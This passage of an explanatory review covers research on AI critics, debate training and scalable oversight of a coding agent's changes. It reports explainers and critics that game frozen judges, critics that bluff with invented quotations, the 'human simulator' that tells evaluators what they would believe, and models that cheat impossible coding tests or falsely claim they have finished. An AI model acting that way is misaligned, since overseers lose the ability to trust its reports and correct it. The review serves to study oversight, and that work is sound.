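A critic can also mislead the overseer by objecting to sound work. In these experiments, the critics invented faults in roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the correct puzzle solutions and 4 to 16 per cent of the correct programs. One critic traced a program by hand, forgot a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the explainer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections are more common for code because a wrong trace looks plausible to a judge that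 isn't running the program. An engineer can run the program, so she should find most of these mistakes quickly.

The critics missed far more faults than they invented. They endorsed between 22 and 53 per cent of the wrong solutions, usually after accepting the explainer's framing of the problem and checking the solution against it. So when a critic raises no objection, that is not strong evidence that a change is safe.

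In earlier studies, too, model-written critiques helped people find flaws but sometimes reported problems that did not exist. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of model-written code. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so we can't assume that critics will improve as fast as explainers.

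Decision accuracy can miss faults that a critic invents. Suppose a critic complains about a harmless line in a pull request that has a serious bug elsewhere. If the engineer rejects the change, the decision counts as correct, but the agent may then rewrite the harmless line and leave the bug in place. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that oversight experiments have rarely checked whether judges found the real flaw. Its datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and most include experts' notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution. One dataset contains arguments that reach the right verdict on whether a program is correct but misidentify its errors.

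*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies a similar approach to reviews of scientific papers. In the study, 45 scientists judged separately whether each criticism was correct, mattered and was supported by the evidence. Two reviews can reach the same overall score with completely different criticisms, and only judging each criticism this way would show which review to trust.

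Sometimes a critic's objection is right and the answer key is wrong. Elasky and colleagues had earlier used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that debate seemed to make judges approve far more wrong programs, a result they traced to the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, both included, but the test accepted only a series one day shorter. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, the judge approved them, and the test marked them wrong. An automated review flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. Evaluators who plant bugs in pull requests also need to check their labels carefully, because a critic will draw attention to any mismatch between the instructions and the tests.

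### Do critics help people?

Most of the evidence on visible work concerns model judges. The human studies are smaller, and their results are less consistent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually right. Its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

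After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its initial answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, but the difference was not significant. The arguments had a clearer effect on the questions that the model got wrong, where people who had read both sides were more accurate. These readers also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

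In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also received the model's own guidance on how to check them. The guidance gave that group no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is more favourable. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a consultant.

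The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and part of its rise may be a return towards the average. Judging from the published percentages, the two groups had about 90 and 80 members, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The study shows that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that a debate leaves them better informed than a consultant would.

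Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. When people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further. If a team can spare two or three engineers to review a risky change, these results favour asking each for a separate verdict before any meeting.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (not quite a significant change), and the small Gemma model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A developer who tested a critic only on a model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much it helps people.

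High confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in both debate studies that measured accuracy above a confidence threshold. In Carro's study, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. In Khan's debates, judges were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and got 94 per cent of those right. An engineer could therefore pass her less confident decisions to a colleague. This may not always work, since confidence rose for wrong answers too in the second Recchia study.

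Tools other than critics can also help overseers. In a controlled study in *ExCritique* (2026), people identified more problematic AI explanations with an interactive display than with a baseline tool, even in a short, timed task. Few studies have compared critics with this kind of help, which takes fewer resources to provide.

### What a critique costs

One critique costs less than a consultancy when the judge is a model. The table gives Elasky and colleagues' estimates per problem for two of their pairings, excluding the cost of producing the solution.

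| What the judge reads | Larger Qwen pair, code | Opus pair, puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 21,100 tokens, $0.016 | 25,100 tokens, $0.43 |
| Solution and one critique | 30,600 tokens, $0.021 | 57,200 tokens, $0.76 |
| Consultancy | 38,000 tokens, $0.035 | 89,600 tokens, $1.48 |
| Full debate | 60,300 tokens, $0.059 | 107,900 tokens, $1.55 |

A full debate used two to three times the resources of a single critique and gave almost the same verdicts. A larger judge is another alternative to a single critique. The Qwen judge the same size as the critic scored 0.80 from the solution alone, while the smaller judge scored 0.66 from the solution alone and 0.85 with one critique.

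People's time is much more expensive. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or more than nine minutes per judgement, and Recchia's participants took about seven minutes per question. If a critique adds two minutes to each review, the earlier check of 2,500 decisions would take 250 hours instead of 208 when half the engineers see critiques, and 292 hours when all of them do. Both groups should receive the agent's description and only one should receive the critique, so that the difference between them measures what the critic adds.

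More criticism can also lead to worse decisions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a reviewer who accepts a claim only after it has passed a series of checks. Each added check makes the reviewer more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. Suppose each check exposes a flawed change half the time, and the engineer wrongly fails a sound change in 5 per cent of checks. If the checks are independent, one check lets through 50 per cent of flawed changes and 95 per cent of sound ones, while five checks let through 3 per cent and 77 per cent. A tired engineer makes more mistakes per check, so a critic that raises ten doubtful objections may well be less useful than one that raises its two best.

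Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic on a small set of labelled cases before relying on it. For pull requests, evaluators could ask the critic for its own verdict on each case and compare its accuracy with that of engineers who see only the code and the description. If the critic is no more accurate than the engineers, its comments will probably take time to read without improving their decisions. If it is more accurate, the evaluators still need to check whether engineers reject its mistaken objections, which they can do by including some cases where the critic has invented a fault.

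## What happens when the explainer and the critic are both trained to win?

Debate training uses the judge's verdicts to train both the explainer and the critic. The experiments with critics described so far trained neither of them on those verdicts. The explainer receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1 based on the judge's approval, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If the judge is asked eight times and sides with the explainer six times, the explainer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A training algorithm then makes each of them more likely to repeat whatever led to a higher reward.

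The judge stays frozen, and the rewards don't depend on the true answers, which researchers use only to measure the effects of training. This setup imitates the situation where debate would be most useful, since a developer who had true answers for every task could train on those instead.

A coding agent in such a game would submit a code change with a description of it, and a critic would attack both. The agent should lose reward whenever the critic exposes an invented claim in the description. But the critic also earns reward when it talks the judge into rejecting sound work, so the game rewards both sides for persuasion as well as accuracy.

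### An early result with hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first study to find that this kind of training could help a judge. The researchers used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the QuALITY reading questions, and hid the story from the judge. They assigned two copies of the model opposite answers to defend. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between trained copies than between untrained ones. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

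After training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. A second judge, which had no role in the training, ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge did (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for the consultants, so they had apparently learned more tricks that suited one particular judge.

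Most of the improvement came from seeing evidence for both answers, and rebuttal added little. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the judge on speeches from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for debates. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model give correct answers more often.

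### Rewards and accuracy in the DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both explainer and critic under different instructions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. Half were used for training and half were held out. The explainer and critic could reason privately, but the judge saw only the solution and the critique. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. The explainer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

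In the baseline without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The explainer's solutions show how this happened. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of them contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. Others used an authoritative tone or declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

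With a critic, the reward rose less and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient. Accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there. The table gives the peaks on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
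| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers shows roughly how much the model could have learned. The researchers therefore report how much of the gap between the judge and the true answers debate closed:

gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45 per cent

That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. Only one run used true answers, and if its real peak were 75.9 per cent, the lower end of the published interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The analysis also counts several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the certainty of the comparison between debate and the baseline.

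The stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points, because without true answers a developer wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

A stable reward in a two-player game can mean that both players have stopped learning, or that they are improving at the same pace. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved during roughly the first 25 per cent of training and the explainer during the first 40 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not appear to be cycling through the same strategies.

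The reward also mattered more than the instructions. By default, the critic was told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic told to attack every solution ended up behaving the same way. An explainer told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it.

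That last result is encouraging but limited, since an instruction is probably much easier to unlearn than a habit of deception learned in training. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. The rewards always add up to 1, so the players can't both gain by cooperating, but models that were already misaligned might collude to fool the judge anyway.

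### Critics that bluff

Debate worked in this experiment only because the critic had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The explainer's accuracy collapsed, probably because an explainer that loses whatever it writes gets no extra reward for being right.

The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless it is constrained.

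A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic can point out in one sentence that line 212 drops the currency code, but might need more than 150 words to explain how two services could each retry the same payment and why the existing tests don't catch it.

People may have a similar weakness for long arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 human judges sided with the debater whose case exploited a cognitive bias, and a bias toward longer arguments was one of those tested. Of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, two sided with that debater, but eight is too few to show that this approach protects people.

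Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the explainer learned to exploit this judge more quickly than it did the normal judge. Adding a critic helped, but the critic relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the explainer had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals.

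Letting the explainer reply to the critique made the weakened judge's verdicts more stable, and the explainer's accuracy nearly matched what it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The replies were not well argued, since the explainer copied the critic's capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, replying didn't help, so an extra round seems most useful when the judge can't check the critique for itself.

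### A worse judge and a better explainer

The critic exploited the judge more openly in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work that found that accuracy rose while reward hacking worsened. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both roles on competition mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged.

In one version, the critic spoke before and after the explainer's reply. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final speech, when the explainer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge stayed accurate for longer, but it also began to reject more correct solutions.

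Yet the solutions kept improving. With the weaker judge, the explainer's final accuracy was higher than after training without a critic, though lower than after training on true answers. These results come from a single random seed. The Qwen model could solve most of the problems from the start, and the researchers had made them harder by limiting each response to 768 tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

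A judge who rejects correct work can still teach the explainer to do correct work. The explainer learns from differences between rewards, so it is enough for correct solutions to win more often than wrong ones. The table shows four invented judges, each reviewing solutions of which 70 per cent are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Judge's accuracy | Extra reward for being correct |
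|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 90% | 40% | 81% | 50 points |
| Approves almost everything | 98% | 95% | 70% | 3 points |
| Swayed by harsh critiques | 30% | 2% | 50% | 28 points |
| Always sides with the critic | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 points |

The judge swayed by harsh critiques is right only half the time, but it gives the explainer a much stronger incentive to be correct than the judge who approves almost everything. That incentive disappears once the critic wins every debate, which is consistent with the collapse in the runs without a word limit. So the important quantity for training is the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong work.

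Kenton and colleagues plan to discard the critic after training and use only the explainer's first answer, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies as long as that answer is correct. Explainer accuracy is the right measure for a developer who wants a model that solves problems.

The engineer still has to decide about each particular change, so a score for explanations should measure how accurately she decides. Suppose training makes 95 per cent of the agent's changes sound, but a harsh critic leads her to reject half of them. The explainer's accuracy would look excellent even though the oversight was failing. The test should give her exactly the material she will have at work, and leave out the critic if she will never see it there.

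The judge in the DeepMind debates could see the critique when it gave its verdicts, so those figures don't measure whether the trained solutions had become easier to judge without one, as an engineer with no critic would have to do. Explainer accuracy is also harder to define for pull requests than for mathematics, because training might improve the code without making the description more truthful.

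### Paying the critic for a correct verdict

If the goal is decision accuracy, developers could reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the right verdict, whether that means approving a sound solution or rejecting a flawed one. The critic would then get no reward for bluffing the judge into rejecting a correct solution.

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a frozen explainer, using known answers for the rewards. The critic improved, but slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. So the critic could learn to recognise wrong answers, but had difficulty convincing the judge of the truth.

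They suggest that the judge did not change its verdicts readily enough, or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. The task may also have contributed, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still end with the right number. Even after the critic pointed out a real flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer was right.

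Of these experiments, this is the most direct test of decision accuracy as a training reward for a critic. It suggests that a developer may need a judge that can follow a good argument before it makes sense to train a critic to provide one. But it doesn't rule out the idea, because the researchers did not establish why learning was slow. The reward also requires known answers, unlike ordinary debate training.

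### Paying only for faults that check out

Another way to discourage bluffing is to check the critic's claim. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to name a specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An outside validator tested the claim. If the fault was real, the critic received a reward of 1 and the generator, which plays the explainer's part here, received 0. Otherwise the rewards were reversed.

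The method rests on a simple observation. An output is fully correct only if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if output *a* passes check *c* and 0 if it fails. The game is then:

max<sub>generator</sub> min<sub>critic</sub> E[ *R*(*a*, *c*) ]

The critic looks for a check that the output will fail, and the generator tries to produce output that passes every check. Nobody has to list all the checks in advance, which would be impossible for most programs.

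In eight-sentence biographies written by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of stated facts that were correct rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A method that verified every fact reached 86.7 per cent, but needed 438,949 validator calls instead of 76,800. On programming, Wu and colleagues ran about 192,000 test cases during training. A method with a fixed set of tests ran 7.86 million and did slightly worse on average across the benchmarks.

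The critic's usefulness depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.9 per cent before training to 60.7 per cent after.

For a pull request, a critic might claim that a particular input would charge a customer twice, and a test run would show whether it does. Writing the claim in capital letters would not change the result. The generator still earns its full reward if the critic overlooks a fault, even a serious one. Because no overseer makes a decision in this game, it rewards sound work but not explanations that help someone judge that work.

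### Does the critic have to be trained?

Training two players is harder than training one, so developers would like to know whether a critic with good instructions would do as well as a trained one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) without training any model. It used best-of-*n* selection instead, which means drawing *n* answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. A larger *n* selects more strongly for answers the judge scores highly, much as longer training would.

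For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them in the main experiments, with its reasoning switched off, and a smaller Qwen model was the judge. The team could then calculate the effect of any amount of selection from the same pool. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom of *N* solutions, best-of-*n* selects it with probability:

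(*k* ÷ *N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1) ÷ *N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Without selection, the top-ranked of 50 solutions has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. With best-of-10, its chance rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent.

A critic can change which solution is selected. Suppose the judge scores one solution 0.9 and another 0.7, but the critiques lower the first score to 0.2 and the second only to 0.6. The second solution is then selected instead of the first. The team could also select the critiques that lowered the score most, which imitates a critic trained to win.

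On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this and also reduced exploitation of the judge on formal mathematical proofs. A round of replies helped further on programming and visual puzzles but worsened results on proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from giving the explainer an equivalent amount of extra reasoning.

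Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference overall. A critic that simply followed its instructions was about as useful as an optimised one. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection increased, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Kenton and colleagues inferred the opposite, that the critic has to train alongside the explainer, because debate with a frozen critic did no better in their preliminary runs than training without a critic. They report this in a single sentence, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The findings may disagree because the experiments differed in several ways.

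Best-of-*n* selection starts afresh with every question, so it can't learn a trick on one and use it on the next, but training can. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to please the judge carried over to held-out problems better than mathematical skill did. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly reports that tricks tied to a form of answer spread beyond the training set, while those tied to a single answer did not. An explainer that meets the same frozen critic thousands of times can learn which kinds of fault the critic overlooks.

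Wu and colleagues observed this directly. Over three rounds of training on programming, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent, while the share for a critic that was also being trained stayed above 39 per cent. On one benchmark, HumanEval, programs written against the frozen critic scored 92.1 per cent and those written against the trained critic scored 93.3 per cent. The difference is only about two problems out of 164, so the critics' rates of exposing errors are the stronger evidence.

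The biography results show how a frozen critic can mislead a developer. The smaller Qwen model had a slightly higher share of correct facts when trained against a frozen critic than against an adapting one (82.5 against 81.7 per cent), but it achieved this by stating less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. A coding agent could similarly escape a predictable critic by leaving the riskiest parts of a change out of its description.

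Averaging may be another part of the explanation. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, a solution's score with the unoptimised critic was averaged over many critiques. In the DeepMind debates, each solution received one critique at a time, so a single bad critique could decide its reward. A follow-up analysis of the Arcadia data found that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had little effect except in programming debates with replies. Some of the apparent benefit of an unoptimised critic may therefore come from averaging over many critiques.

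The critics may also have differed in quality. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that an untrained critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may well have been better at this than its small judge. A frozen critic in the DeepMind runs might have had a smaller advantage over its judge, or might have missed more of the explainer's mistakes as they became subtler.

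Adaptation by the explainer seems the most likely main cause, because it is the only candidate that researchers have observed during training. If so, the two findings are compatible. A well-instructed critic may be enough for choosing among finished explanations, while long training would require a critic that adapts as the explainer does. An experiment could test this by training one explainer against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with the same models, judge and number of critiques per solution. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

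### What debate training costs

Debate training needs more steps than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the explainer and critic stable, and only about half of each batch trained the explainer to write solutions. Every solution also needs a critique, which gives the judge more to read before each of its eight verdicts.

The explainer and the critic can share one set of model weights, as they did at DeepMind, but learning one role may then interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but would take twice the memory. Developers also have to write more software and find limits, such as word limits, that keep either role from dominating. The right word limit for mathematics may be wrong for code, and finding the right one for each subject takes further runs.

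Small training experiments are affordable. The Wells team estimated about $250 for a run of 100 steps with 512 debates each, before any repeats or comparisons. The selection method avoids training but is still expensive, because the number of texts multiplies with every round. Fifty solutions, with 50 critiques each and 20 replies to every critique, come to more than 52,000 texts per question. Arcadia Alignment puts the cost at about $500 per question, plus $3 for the judge, or about $14,000 for 28 questions. Most of that pays for the replies. Without them, each question would need 2,550 texts.

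## Do results on known answers carry over to decisions nobody can check?

All the tests described so far need cases with known answers, but overseers most need trustworthy explanations when nobody, including the evaluators, can establish the answer. How well a score carries over to those cases depends partly on where the known answers come from.

| Source of known answers | Example | Likely bias |
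|---|---|---|
| Automatic checkers | A test suite for a program | Favours tasks with clear-cut answers and misses whatever the tests don't cover |
| Experts who know more than the overseer | Senior payment engineers label changes that newcomers then review | Includes mistakes the experts share and leaves out questions they disagree on |
| Planted errors | Evaluators add a bug to a sound change | Covers only faults that somebody thought of |
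| Outcomes learned later | A customer reports a bug a month after the merge | Misses slower faults, and changes that reviewers rejected and nobody ever ran |

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the tasks that such sources mostly leave out. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically wrong. One of their examples is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a more powerful one. For the engineer, such a task might be predicting whether a new design for the payment system will cause trouble in five years.

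### Sandwiching

Researchers can imitate decisions nobody can check by choosing overseers who know less than the available experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of the overseers and that of the experts. The overseers have to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who assess the result only at the end. If an oversight technique lets non-experts reach expert-level results, it might also help experts get results beyond their own ability from a system more capable than any of them.

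Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, with answer keys in place of experts. Ten people answered either exam questions from MMLU or reading questions about a 5,000-word story they could consult for only five minutes. Chatting with an unreliable AI assistant made them up to 36 percentage points more accurate than they were alone, and about 10 points more accurate than the assistant. These results exclude one person from each group of five who had beaten the model's best result without help. This fits the design, which requires overseers who know less than the model, but it leaves only four people per task. The participants in Recchia's later experiment did worse than the model's first answers.

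A full sandwiching project has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they think they have succeeded, and then the experts check. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to check the result once the system is more capable than every expert. But each round of expert feedback fits the method to the test tasks, just as repeated scoring fits an explainer to its test cases.

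The analogy is weakest where a more capable system would make different mistakes from today's models. Sandwiching experiments can only count errors that experts recognise, because experts mark the answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors that don't resemble human ones, and to produce some arguments that no person can follow.

### Telling the truth or telling evaluators what they would believe

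Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raise a deeper objection in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners judge its plans by what a camera will show, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks as good as one that protects it. To predict the camera's picture, the system must have worked out that the swap would happen, so the owners train it to answer questions about what is really going on. But they can train it only on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer.

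Two different systems would do equally well in that training. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the same evidence and gives that as its answer. They give identical answers wherever the person is right, so the training doesn't select for the direct translator. If people label some cases wrongly, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

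Suppose evaluators ask two coding agents whether each of 100 pull requests is safe, and the correct answers are already known. The first agent reports the truth, and the second reports what the evaluators would believe after a careful investigation. Later, both agents describe ten real changes, each with a fault that the evaluators could not have recognised, such as an error that occurs only when two servers' clocks drift apart in a particular way.

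| Cases | Agent that reports the truth | Agent that reports what evaluators would believe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test cases, all labelled correctly | Scores 100 | Scores 100 |
| The same cases, two of them labelled wrongly | Scores 98 | Scores 100 |
| 10 real changes with an unrecognisable fault | Reports 10 faults | Calls all 10 safe |

Known-answer cases can still separate an agent that tells the truth from one that tells the engineer what she already believes. Evaluators can plant a bug that she would miss, so they know more than she does. They can learn more by waiting to see outcomes. But if they wait a month, an agent that reports only what it predicts they will have discovered by then would still get full marks, and would not mention a fault that takes a year to appear.

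Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator. They think it also plausible that a system would just translate what it has worked out. But it has been hard to rule out the simulator. One proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, was to reward answers that respond more to changes in the system's internal state, since a simulator would ignore much of that state. But a simulator could earn this reward by using its internal state to choose randomly among stories that a person would believe.

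### From easy cases to hard ones

The most common reply is that good behaviour learned on easy cases will carry over to hard ones. Researchers can test part of this by training a model on easy problems and scoring it on hard problems whose answers they also know.

The results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of its simpler task instances. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, improved performance on harder instances. Reinforcement learning carried over best. But when the same procedures appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

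Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They used the results of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks, and sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels. They then trained seven models on one level at a time. The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to the ones they were trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before this training. On one benchmark, a model trained on the easiest questions did well on neighbouring levels, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the scale.

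All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, which was also the one method that failed in the Qwen experiment, so the two results may not conflict. Kordi and colleagues review earlier studies that found better transfer, including one in which reward models trained on easy problems could judge harder ones. Those studies mostly used human ratings of difficulty and only two or three levels. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, were often poor guides to what is hard for models. Training cases that people can check are therefore not necessarily easy for the model.

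Neither experiment addresses the objection about latent knowledge, because both tested whether a model could solve harder problems, not whether it would report what it knew when evaluators were likely to believe something else. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task that nobody can grade. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to grade the task.

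Some evidence also suggests that models become less honest as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on two models from the spring of 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but the results show that a model's honesty about work it can do may not carry over to work it can't.

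### Mistakes that nobody can locate

A critic could in principle expose an explainer that says only what evaluators would believe. But the critic may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people about physics questions. They call an argument obfuscated when it has many steps, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

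They illustrate the idea with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could still argue that it has none, because there is no factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the judge picks a claim and asks for details, the dishonest debater can split the range it covers in two again.

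Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example. The physics arguments were harder to judge, because the honest explanations were also long and would have failed if a single step had been wrong. A judge checking steps in either an honest or a dishonest argument would find almost all of them correct. The honest debater might be relying on intuition from having seen many similar problems, which is hard to pass on to a judge.

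Checking steps at random helps only with short arguments. If one step is wrong, checking five steps finds it 25 per cent of the time in a 20-step argument, but only 0.1 per cent of the time in a 5,000-step one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong.

Known-answer cases rarely contain obfuscated arguments. Most are short, so that an overseer can decide in minutes. Evaluators who plant a bug know where it is, and a strong critic has a reasonable chance of finding it. Evaluators also tend to discard cases whose answers they can't establish. A critic that does well on 200 planted bugs may therefore be of little use when an agent defends a redesign of the whole payment system with thousands of individually reasonable claims.

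### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. The paper calls the explainer the prover and the critic the estimator.

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
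3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the prover says "too low", it earns the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the estimator's probability. If it says "too high", it earns the negative of that amount. In the last round, the outcome is the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, the outcome is calculated from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the estimator loses if its estimates are inconsistent in a way the prover can predict.

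Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its average earnings are:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

The prover gains nothing by hiding the mistake. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the same bet earns 0.1 every time. The prover also gets a reward at the start that depends on how likely the estimator thinks the prover's overall answer is.

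Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can do well in this game, and that an estimator can hold a dishonest one to a low average reward without using vastly more computation. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined one of the assumptions wrongly. The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions:

- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
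- The argument is stable. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is preferably small.

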